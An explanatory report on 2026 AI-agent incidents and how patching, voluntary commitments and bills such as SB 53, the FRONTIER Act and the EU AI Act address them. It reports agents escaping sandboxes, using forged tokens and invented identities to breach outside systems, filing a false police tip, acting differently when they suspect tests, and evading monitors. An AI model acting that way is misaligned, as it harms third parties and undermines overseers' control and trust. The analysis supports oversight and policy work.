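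Redesigned systems will need patches too. The flaws OpenClaw had to fix included ways around the sandbox, and OpenAI's agents escaped from sandboxes in July. But engineers can completely repair a faulty sandbox or permission check, just as they can replace an unsafe database query. They have no comparable repair for a model's judgement about whose instructions to follow. The best reason to redesign is to move more of the security into code that patches can fix.

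### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Patching has to keep up with the discovery of new flaws. By mid-November, people and AI tools had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

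That share gives some support to patching, because a firm that identifies the flaws attackers are likely to use can leave the rest for later. But if the share stays at 1.4% while the total roughly doubles to 100,000, attackers would exploit about 1,400 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The figure for 2026 may also rise, since attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws recorded in the autumn. These counts cover all software, so they measure the environment in which agents operate more than the agents' own weaknesses.

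AI can also help shorten the list. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which has used successive Claude models to search its Firefox browser for flaws. Grinstead says each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous model's results. Firefox's code may have been getting safer all along, but how many of its remaining bugs could be found depended on the searcher's ability. An attacker with an equally capable model could have found the same bugs.

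*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November, covers VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded repair. Some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger doesn't yet show. A company can work faster on its own code, as Anthropic did when it fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Outside maintainers have to check each report first, and OpenClaw's maintainers found that more than half of the reports they received were invalid.

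### Agents that leave their tasks

The strongest evidence that developers can also train away misbehaviour comes from Anthropic's sandbox tests. The company ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, the share of scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The share was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, two other recent models.

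Mythos 5 had also behaved worse than other models in a real incident. In July the UK AI Security Institute asked it to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic later replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Such a large difference suggests that the behaviour depends on how a developer trains a model, so better training could reduce it. But the institute found that other models also carried out unauthorised attacks of this type in simulations.

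In some cases a simpler repair would have helped. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes an incident from January 2026 in which an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its practice target, which made the task impossible. It tried to leave the task eight times, but the test had no way to exit. It then reached the open internet through a misconfigured connection and broke into a stranger's machine. A working exit or a closed connection might have prevented the attack. Anthropic says many of the behaviours in its four incidents have changed considerably across model generations.

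The low rate for Mythos 5.2 is harder to interpret because it and Fable 5.2, which share the same underlying model, wrote that they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 avoids forbidden files partly because it suspects a test, the 3.1% could understate how often it would take them in real use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations that awareness of being evaluated may be more common than the company believes.

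Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK institute found that Mythos 5's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated to justify attacking them. A model that has learned to expect tests might therefore do real damage because it believes the target is simulated. The fall from 39% to 3.1% may be real despite these two effects, but outsiders can't tell how much of it would persist in ordinary work.

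### Small chances over long runs

Even a real fall in the rate of violations may not be enough for agents that work for a long time. If each action independently has the same probability p of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, an agent has about a 63% chance of breaking a rule at least once in 1,000 actions. Cutting p a hundredfold, to 0.001%, lowers that chance to about 1%.

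| Number of actions | Chance of a violation at 0.1% per action | Chance of a violation at 0.001% per action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost certain | More than 99.9% |

The improvement helps a firm that runs one agent for an afternoon a great deal, but it helps a developer that runs thousands less. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board during the July breach. If each had taken 1,000 actions at the improved rate, the developer should still have expected about 12 violations. A firm that makes its agents 100 times safer per action and then gives them 100 times as much work should expect as many violations as before.

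The assumption of independence is often wrong. In the graphical test of Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts had been independent, attackers would have succeeded at least once within eight attempts about 79% of the time. It actually took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%, presumably because the model was vulnerable in some scenarios and resistant in others. When failures cluster like this, the formula overstates the chance that a given run will contain a violation.

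Clustering, however, concentrates violations in fewer runs without lowering their average number, and those runs can then go very badly. The probability of a violation also varies with the situation. Mythos 5 attacked the GitHub project in 83% of replays from one point, a rate that an average over all its work would hide. Impossible tasks raised the risk in July, and attackers will look for the conditions in which an agent is weakest.

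Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models, and found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. If 0.01% is an upper limit and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 responses is under 10%. The model was trying to finish its user's task in these cases, so most may have done little harm. The figure leaves out any cases the monitoring missed. The model's system card, which gives this figure, also reports that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection in tests. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

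Software outside the model can also provide a hundredfold improvement. If it stops 99 of every 100 violations, the chance that one gets through in 1,000 actions falls from 63% to about 1%. This assumes the software is no more likely to fail on the violations that are easiest for an agent to commit. If a firm made both improvements and their failures were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.01%.

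### Evidence that would settle the matter

Neither side yet has a record of how often agents fail in ordinary work. The published rates are per test scenario, test run or completion, under conditions that differ between companies. A better measure would be control incidents and near misses per hour of agent work, counted the same way for each new release by an independent body. That body would need to separate incidents by type of task and by the safeguards in place, and to search just as thoroughly each time, since a more thorough search finds more incidents.

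Serious incidents are rare, so measuring their rate would take many hours of agent work. If a new release halved the rate from one incident per 10,000 hours to one per 20,000, then over 100,000 hours with each release, the old one should have about ten incidents and the new one about five, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over a million hours each, the expected counts would be about 100 and 50, which would be hard to explain by chance. Only developers and very large users have records of that much agent work, so an outside body would need access to their logs. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the company's four incidents independently, but while the investigation may explain their causes, it won't produce a rate.

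For prompt injection, the body would also have to set the number of attempts an attacker gets, because the success rate after one attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can make 200. New attackers would need to design new scenarios for each release, so that developers couldn't simply train on the old ones.

Supporters of patching would have good reason to treat the remaining flaws as a shrinking list if the rates kept falling across releases and stayed low when agents received new tools and faced new attackers. If the rates fell only in familiar situations and jumped whenever the tools or attackers changed, there would be a much stronger case for limiting what an agent can do, regardless of its model's output.

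## Whether firms improve without legal compulsion

Agents will fail less often with each release only if their developers keep looking for failures and paying to fix them. Supporters of patching and voluntary standards think developers already have enough reason to do this. Supporters of regulation expect firms to do only the cheap and visible parts of this work.

A law could make firms report more incidents, make them adopt better safeguards, or reduce the number of incidents, and evidence for one effect is not evidence for the others. A strict reporting law might double the number of recorded incidents in its first year even as agents became safer. A firm could also report every incident promptly without improving its sandboxes.

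### How long victims waited in 2026

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach in July, five days before OpenAI's admission. It released a detailed timeline on 27 July, which came to 23 pages when Forlini printed it. OpenAI's update the next day had seven bullet points. Executives elsewhere in the industry wanted more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published the 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after its admission.

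Major news reports or official documents give dates for three other cases.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Victim told | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's systems | 9–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 23 September |
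| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | Late July | Date not stated | Google, 18 September, after reporters asked |
| Anthropic's Claude sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Anthropic, in October |

Documents tabled in Australia's parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, put the breach at around 4 to 5am on 19 June and OpenAI's email to the agency at 2.42am on 10 September, 83 days later, both in Australian time. The delay is usually given as 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, which counts from 18 June. That figure seems to combine an American date for the breach with an Australian date for the email.

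OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the company knew about it for at least 29 days before writing to the victim. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. For up to 54 days before that, OpenAI had not found the breach.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a false tip through the page's form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not barred it from submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police system marked the tip as spam,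 so detectives never received it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover what had happened and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

Reporting deadlines normally run from the day a firm discovers an incident, so they can shorten only the time between discovery and reporting. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the Philadelphia delay from 81 days to 75, and the Australian one from 83 days to at most 57. Finding incidents sooner depends on monitoring, which a reporting law doesn't directly require.

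Victims also need to receive the message. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checks once a day. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and complained to Sam Altman about the delay. A law could easily fix this part of the problem by naming an office that firms must contact.

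The Google case is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of voluntary disclosure, because four developers had breaches caused by the same fault. In late July Irregular told each developer about the breaches its faulty test scenario had allowed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed theirs by the time Google confirmed its own on 18 September, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google says it made sure the three breached companies knew, but it told the public only after journalists asked. It compared the intrusions to a "bug bounty", a scheme that pays hackers for finding flaws, and said they had caused no damage, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*. That comparison is weak because companies with bug bounties invite the hackers. With no specific duty to publish,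 Google did not follow the other developers' example for weeks.

### What firms published unprompted

Firms have disclosed a great deal voluntarily. Anthropic reviewed its old test runs after OpenAI's admission, and later published the false tip and the visa applications. OpenAI reviewed what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. In September it disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. These searches were expensive and embarrassing, and they produced most of what the public knows.

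Other facts came out only through outsiders. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* described further Reuters reporting that the agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI replied that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misbehaviour found in training and testing, and that it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways. On 16 September, OpenAI published its own reporting framework along with six cases. These did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for more than a month. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "slow track", so the public may hear about them later than about incidents that harmed nobody.

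OpenAI also limited the outside investigation, asking METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates leave out the May message board and the 27 June alert, which gave OpenAI's staff their best chances to prevent the breach. The published account of those events comes from OpenAI.

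Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August for its safety protocols, records of its models' behaviour and an account of the damage, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI published its technical report two days later, but had promised it a month earlier, so the subpoena probably did not cause it. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that California issued a subpoena on 30 September. Between the two subpoenas, Senator Josh Hawley, who complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", sent the company 16 questions. None of the facts about the 2026 incidents in this account came from these demands, though results may appear later in court filings or settlements. The most detailed timeline of the Medicare breach came from nearly 100 pages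 of emails and messages that the Australian government tabled at a senator's request.

Firms acted under legal pressure throughout. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when OpenAI admitted its role, and the FRONTIER Act reached Congress two days later. Some of what firms volunteered may have been an attempt to head off new laws or to look cooperative to prosecutors. But openness also carries legal risk. A nonprofit group has sued OpenAI over the July breach, and Alabama is investigating whether the company broke consumer protection law. Google avoided much of this attention for two months by publishing nothing. A disclosure duty that applied to every developer would remove that advantage.

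### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

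The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, so the laboratories whose agents caused the 2026 incidents generally had the best records.

The scores varied as much between promises as between companies. Every company published something about what its models could do, which is also good marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Protection of model weights scored worst, with eleven of the sixteen companies at zero. (The paper gives the average for weights as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it reports.)

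A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have had good reasons to keep its security measures private. Seven of the eight commitments didn't require companies to publish anything about how they met them. The scores therefore measure how much outsiders could confirm, so firms may have kept some promises better than the scores suggest. They might also have done much of this work without promising to. The study's clearest lesson is that the commitments gave nobody the job of checking whether companies kept them. The White House Accord of September 2026 improves on this by requiring outside auditors, but it doesn't require them to publish their findings.

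At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks from their models. By November 2025, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Firms that published frameworks have often changed them without clearly saying so. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks and compared each change with the developer's own description of the revision. The descriptions did not fully identify 64% of material changes and left out 30% altogether. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, and descriptions were more likely to miss a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%). Some firms were more open than others. Anthropic has published marked-up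 copies of several revisions that show every change to the text, while xAI revised its framework four times without explanation.

An Anthropic Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who designed the categories, reviewed about a third of the results. No second person coded the changes independently. Zhu's review mostly moved changes out of the "silent" category, so it did not favour the hypothesis. A weaker written promise also doesn't prove weaker conduct, because a firm may drop a rule that served no purpose. But voluntary standards depend on customers and insurers for enforcement, and neither can rely much on a commitment that a firm can quietly revise.

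### Breach notification, card payments and insurance

Other industries have longer experience, beginning with laws that require firms to tell people when their personal data has leaked. California's took effect in 2003, and most other states followed over the next few years. In 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records to criminals. It first notified about 35,000 people in California, then the only state with such a law, and notified roughly 110,000 more after officials elsewhere protested. Because the firm, the breach and the harm were the same in every state, the difference in the first notices is strong evidence that the law increased reporting.

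In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that state disclosure laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states passed their laws in different years, they could compare changes in states with a law to changes in states that did not yet have one, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends. An earlier version of the paper, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect.

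The reduction could have come from firms protecting data better, or from victims being warned in time to watch their accounts. The second explanation applies readily to AI agents, since Services Australia began repairing its portal within days of reading OpenAI's email. The 6.1% figure doesn't apply to them, because it is an average over thousands of organisations, most of them far less able than a leading laboratory to investigate their own systems.

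The study's design is also hard to repeat for AI. It measured harm by victims' complaints, so a law that made firms report more breaches could not by itself inflate the count. Most AI incidents are known only because the developer disclosed them, so a reporting law could raise the count even if harm stayed the same. The study could also compare states with and without a law, because each state's law protected its own residents. California's law covers a handful of laboratories at once, which leaves no similar group of firms outside the law for comparison.

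Card payments show what a private standard can achieve when its sponsors have the power to enforce it. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card networks introduced a common security standard for businesses that handle card data. They enforce it by contract through the banks that process payments. These banks can face fines and pass them on to shops, and a shop can lose the ability to take cards. But Verizon's *2020 Payment Security Report* found that only 27.9% of the organisations it assessed in 2019 had stayed fully compliant between their annual checks, down from 55.4% in 2016. These were Verizon's own clients and cases, not a random sample. Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from its systems.

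The networks had more success when they changed who paid for fraud. From October 2015, the US networks generally made shops without chip readers pay for counterfeit-card fraud that a chip would have stopped. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with the readers had fallen by more than three-quarters. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and some criminals moved to online fraud instead.

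A shop that loses access to Visa loses much of its business, but no single customer, cloud provider or insurer has that much power over an AI laboratory such as OpenAI or Google. The card networks also had a direct interest in reducing fraud within their own system, whereas the victims of the 2026 incidents were mostly outsiders. The warning about certificates still applies, because the Accord's auditors will also judge a firm at a single point in time.

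Observer presents insurers' demand for multi-factor authentication as a success but gives no measure of the demand's effect. *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) compared business accounts with and without the safeguard and estimated that using it cut the risk of compromise by about 99%. To find the effect of insurers' demands, researchers would also need to know how many firms adopted it only because an insurer insisted, at a time when a wave of ransomware was giving every firm its own reasons to do so.

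Insurers also have to trust what customers tell them. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that its customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. An insurer that covers thousands of firms can absorb such surprises and learn from the claims, but with six or so laboratories and few claims, it would have little basis for setting a price. Simple requirements would transfer best to AI laboratories. An insurer could ask whether a laboratory tests that its "offline" environments are offline before each run, which is almost as easy to check as a login setting and much easier to check than "adequate containment".

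### Early evidence from California

California's law has been in force for eleven months, but there is no public count of the incidents reported under it. Developers file reports through the state Office of Emergency Services' portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which doesn't give the number received. The law exempts these reports from the state's public records law, according to the clause reproduced by CounselStack. Legislators and the governor may see them with sensitive details removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

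The summary may contain few reports even if firms obey the law. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Another category, for models that use deception to subvert their developer's controls, might cover some cases. The Medicare breach and the false police tip injured nobody, so they probably fall outside the definition. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

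SB 53 has visibly affected firms' paperwork. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework in December 2025, weeks before the law took effect, and Zhu found that its promise to explain material changes within 30 days repeats the statute almost word for word. However, Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check its list of changes against the old texts. The statute requires firms to justify a revision but not to list every change, and Zhu argues that only a list would let outsiders hold firms to their commitments.

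There is no sign yet that California's law has affected safeguards or the number of incidents. The incidents happened while it was in force, throughout the spring and summer of 2026, though nobody can say how many there would have been without it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) regard the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and think California still has to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Three contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the filings.

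### What would settle the question

The first test comes within weeks. Under the Accord they agreed with the White House in December, the six companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If several miss these dates while Congress is considering a binding law, it would be hard to argue that voluntary promises are enough. Meeting the dates would be weaker evidence that such promises work, because hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size. The evidence would be much stronger if an auditor reported a serious weakness and the company delayed a profitable release to fix it.

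Reporting speed is the easiest of the three effects to measure. For each incident, an outside body could record the days from occurrence to discovery and from discovery to notifying the victim. New York's 72-hour rule begins on 1 January 2027 and, like California's, will cover only some incidents. If firms reported the covered incidents within days but took weeks to report the rest, the law would be the likely reason. If they reported both equally fast, the reason might be the voluntary federal practices or the White House's October demand for immediate disclosure. With so few firms and incidents, one unusual case could distort the result.

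Finding out whether firms improve without legal compulsion requires inspecting their safeguards directly. The same outside testers could attack several laboratories' containment before and after a new legal duty took effect, using methods the laboratories had not seen. If a company had already made the repairs, its results would change little, which would support the voluntary approach.

A drop in incidents would be the hardest effect to prove. Researchers would need a count like the identity-theft study's, which didn't depend on firms' willingness to disclose. Victims' reports alone wouldn't be enough. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but Services Australia, the Philadelphia police and the two companies that Anthropic reached after its tests noticed nothing until a developer told them. An independent body would have to compare victims' records with developers' logs, for all the large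 laboratories and over several years.

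## Whether each proposal would have reached the July breach

California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026, but Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Mission Local, 2026).

The breach is hard for any law to cover because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the activity, the agents were taking a test inside the company, no one was hurt, and the agents had not been told to attack Hugging Face.

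Timing is also a problem because reporting deadlines usually start when a developer learns of an incident. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after it ended. But its staff had seen forbidden internet access in late May and investigated an alert on 27 June. Axios reported that these were among the signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A deadline of a week or less, counted from the June alert, would have expired before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

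### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House draft of the AI Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it offers the AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. OpenAI's research model fails both tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the activity, was on sale, but the revenue test could exclude it too. If "technology" in the bill means a single model, the bill doesn't cover any new model in its first calendar year, because the model earned nothing the year before. If it means a whole product line, Sol probably qualifies.

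Even then, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", but a set of 898 scored tasks is a structured test on any ordinary reading. That holds even though a lawyer could argue that the breach happened outside red-teaming, or adversarial testing, because the bill's definition requires a "controlled environment" and the agents were roaming the internet. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* also concludes that the breach would probably not have triggered the bill's emergency powers.

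The Department of Homeland Security could fix only part of this. The bill lets the department revise the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, so it might extend them to unreleased models. The department has no similar power over the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to remove the testing exclusion.

The bill's main remedy would also have added little. OpenAI could already stop its agents, but in June and early July the people able to do so did not think they needed to. The company stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing.

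### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer releases it. OpenAI has described its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but has not published how much computing power it used in training. A developer might argue that a model it never sells falls outside the definition, which covers only models "used in interstate or foreign commerce". But that reading would fit poorly with the bill's many references to internal use.

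The breach probably counts as a "loss of control", which a developer must report even if it causes no injury. The bill exempts evaluations only from a separate category, for models that deceive their developer, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could argue that it kept control because it could have ended the runs at any time.

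A developer would have 72 hours from when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If that period had started on 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public. If it had started with the 27 June alert, the deadline would have been 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

The bill does not settle which date applies. Courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn at work, so the on-call staff's knowledge might have been enough. But the staff had seen network scanning and an improvised message board and judged that neither was a reason to stop the run, so they could have sincerely said they did not believe they had lost control.

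An early report would have gone to the Under Secretary of Commerce, who could have ordered an extra assessment by an independent verification organisation, though eleven days would have been very little time for one. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, since it requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could perhaps have argued that agents with administrator access to a platform many developers rely on posed such a risk, but the intrusion was over by the time OpenAI knew about the access.

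The bill's preventive duties might have mattered more. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) lists internal use among the risks that large developers must report, which indicates that the duties would have applied to the research model from the start. A verifier with access to OpenAI's systems could have noticed that many sandboxes shared one package server that could reach the internet. But the verifier's job would be to assess catastrophic risk, and in May a shared package server might not have looked like one.

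### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The third bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the AI Incident Reporting Act, fits the breach most closely. It applies to anyone who "develops or trains" a model that the Commerce Department has designated, whether or not the model has been released. A developer must report behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if the attempt fails.

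The bill excludes behaviour only if it appears solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, the model is not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. OpenAI could argue that the breach meets the last condition, because attempts to compromise outside systems could fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with OpenAI's commercial instructions and software. But the breach appears to fail the first condition, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on its own test programs, not on Artifactory or Hugging Face.

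The seven-day deadline would have fallen on 27 July if counted from when OpenAI identified its agents. If counted from the June alert, it would have fallen on 4 July, three days before OpenAI resumed testing. Because the bill also covers attempts, the forbidden internet access seen in late May might have required a report by early June.

A separate clause requires developers to disclose abilities that could seriously accelerate attacks on important software, including finding flaws and chaining them together. The test results might have shown such abilities, so the clause could have required a report even if the agents had stayed in their sandboxes.

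The bill's weakness is that it limits how officials may use a report. Its public-safety exception might have allowed a warning to other companies, but in June nobody could have known which companies to warn.

### SB 53 and the problem of proving deception

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. A third kind covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which, as in the FRONTIER Act, means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach could therefore qualify only under the fourth, deception. This requires a model to deceive its developer in order to subvert its controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

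*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this definition to the July breach. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, though the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. They also thought the evaluation exception arguably did not apply, since ExploitGym was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to prove, because the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. According to their article, New York and Illinois use the same definition.

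The case for coverage is stronger now than when Snow testified. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, published 16 days later, describes an agent that used a forged token to get administrator access to Artifactory, which is deception directed at one of the developer's controls. OpenAI has also called the breach a "warning shot" and said that highly capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. A regulator could cite that as evidence of increased risk, but a developer could reply that nothing in July came near a catastrophe.

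Arnold and Llerena object to a definition that requires this much analysis. A report should supply the information needed to judge whether a model deceived its developer or became more dangerous, yet SB 53 makes those judgements a condition of reporting. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, or revealed a failure of safeguards. The developer could send a short notice first and the details after containing the problem.

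A report under SB 53 would also contain little. It must include the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short, plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary 37-page report gave the public far more information.

SB 53 did cover the research model in another way, by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI could therefore have broken the law by ignoring its own framework, even if it had no duty to report the breach. The California attorney general's investigation might establish whether it did. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a shutdown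 switch.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption probably applies to OpenAI's research model, which the company never planned to sell. The case for applying the Act to GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger, because it was already a commercial model. Agents running on Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

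Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. Copying a test dataset may not count as a serious incident. The European Commission could not fine these developers until 2 August 2026, after the breach.

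The law is vaguest about cooperation among agents, which is what made the July breach unusual. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that the EU's code of practice acknowledges risks that emerge only when agents interact, but gives no guidance on how to reduce them or whether model developers are responsible for them. They also want the AI Office to explain what counts as adequate protection against loss of control for an agent. These gaps make it hard to accept the EU technology chief's view that the act is already sufficient for rogue AI.

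The act's rules for high-risk systems also fit commercial agents poorly. Developers must measure accuracy, which is only possible when a task has a correct answer, but an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention has no single correct output. The data rules are written for developers who assemble their data before a system goes into use, but an agent keeps collecting data as it works. The rules do not require many private employers to assess effects on people's rights, and the assessments they do require are periodic, although an agent's decisions may change between them.

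Gardhouse and Oueslati also cite Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage. The stop button the act requires could not have restored the system. Better technical standards could address several of these problems without amending the act, but the act would still not cover an unreleased research model.

### Computer-crime law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the legal news site Above the Law describes as notoriously broad, makes it a crime to access a protected computer without authorisation. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the agents' conduct would probably have been illegal if a person had done it. But the act requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out.

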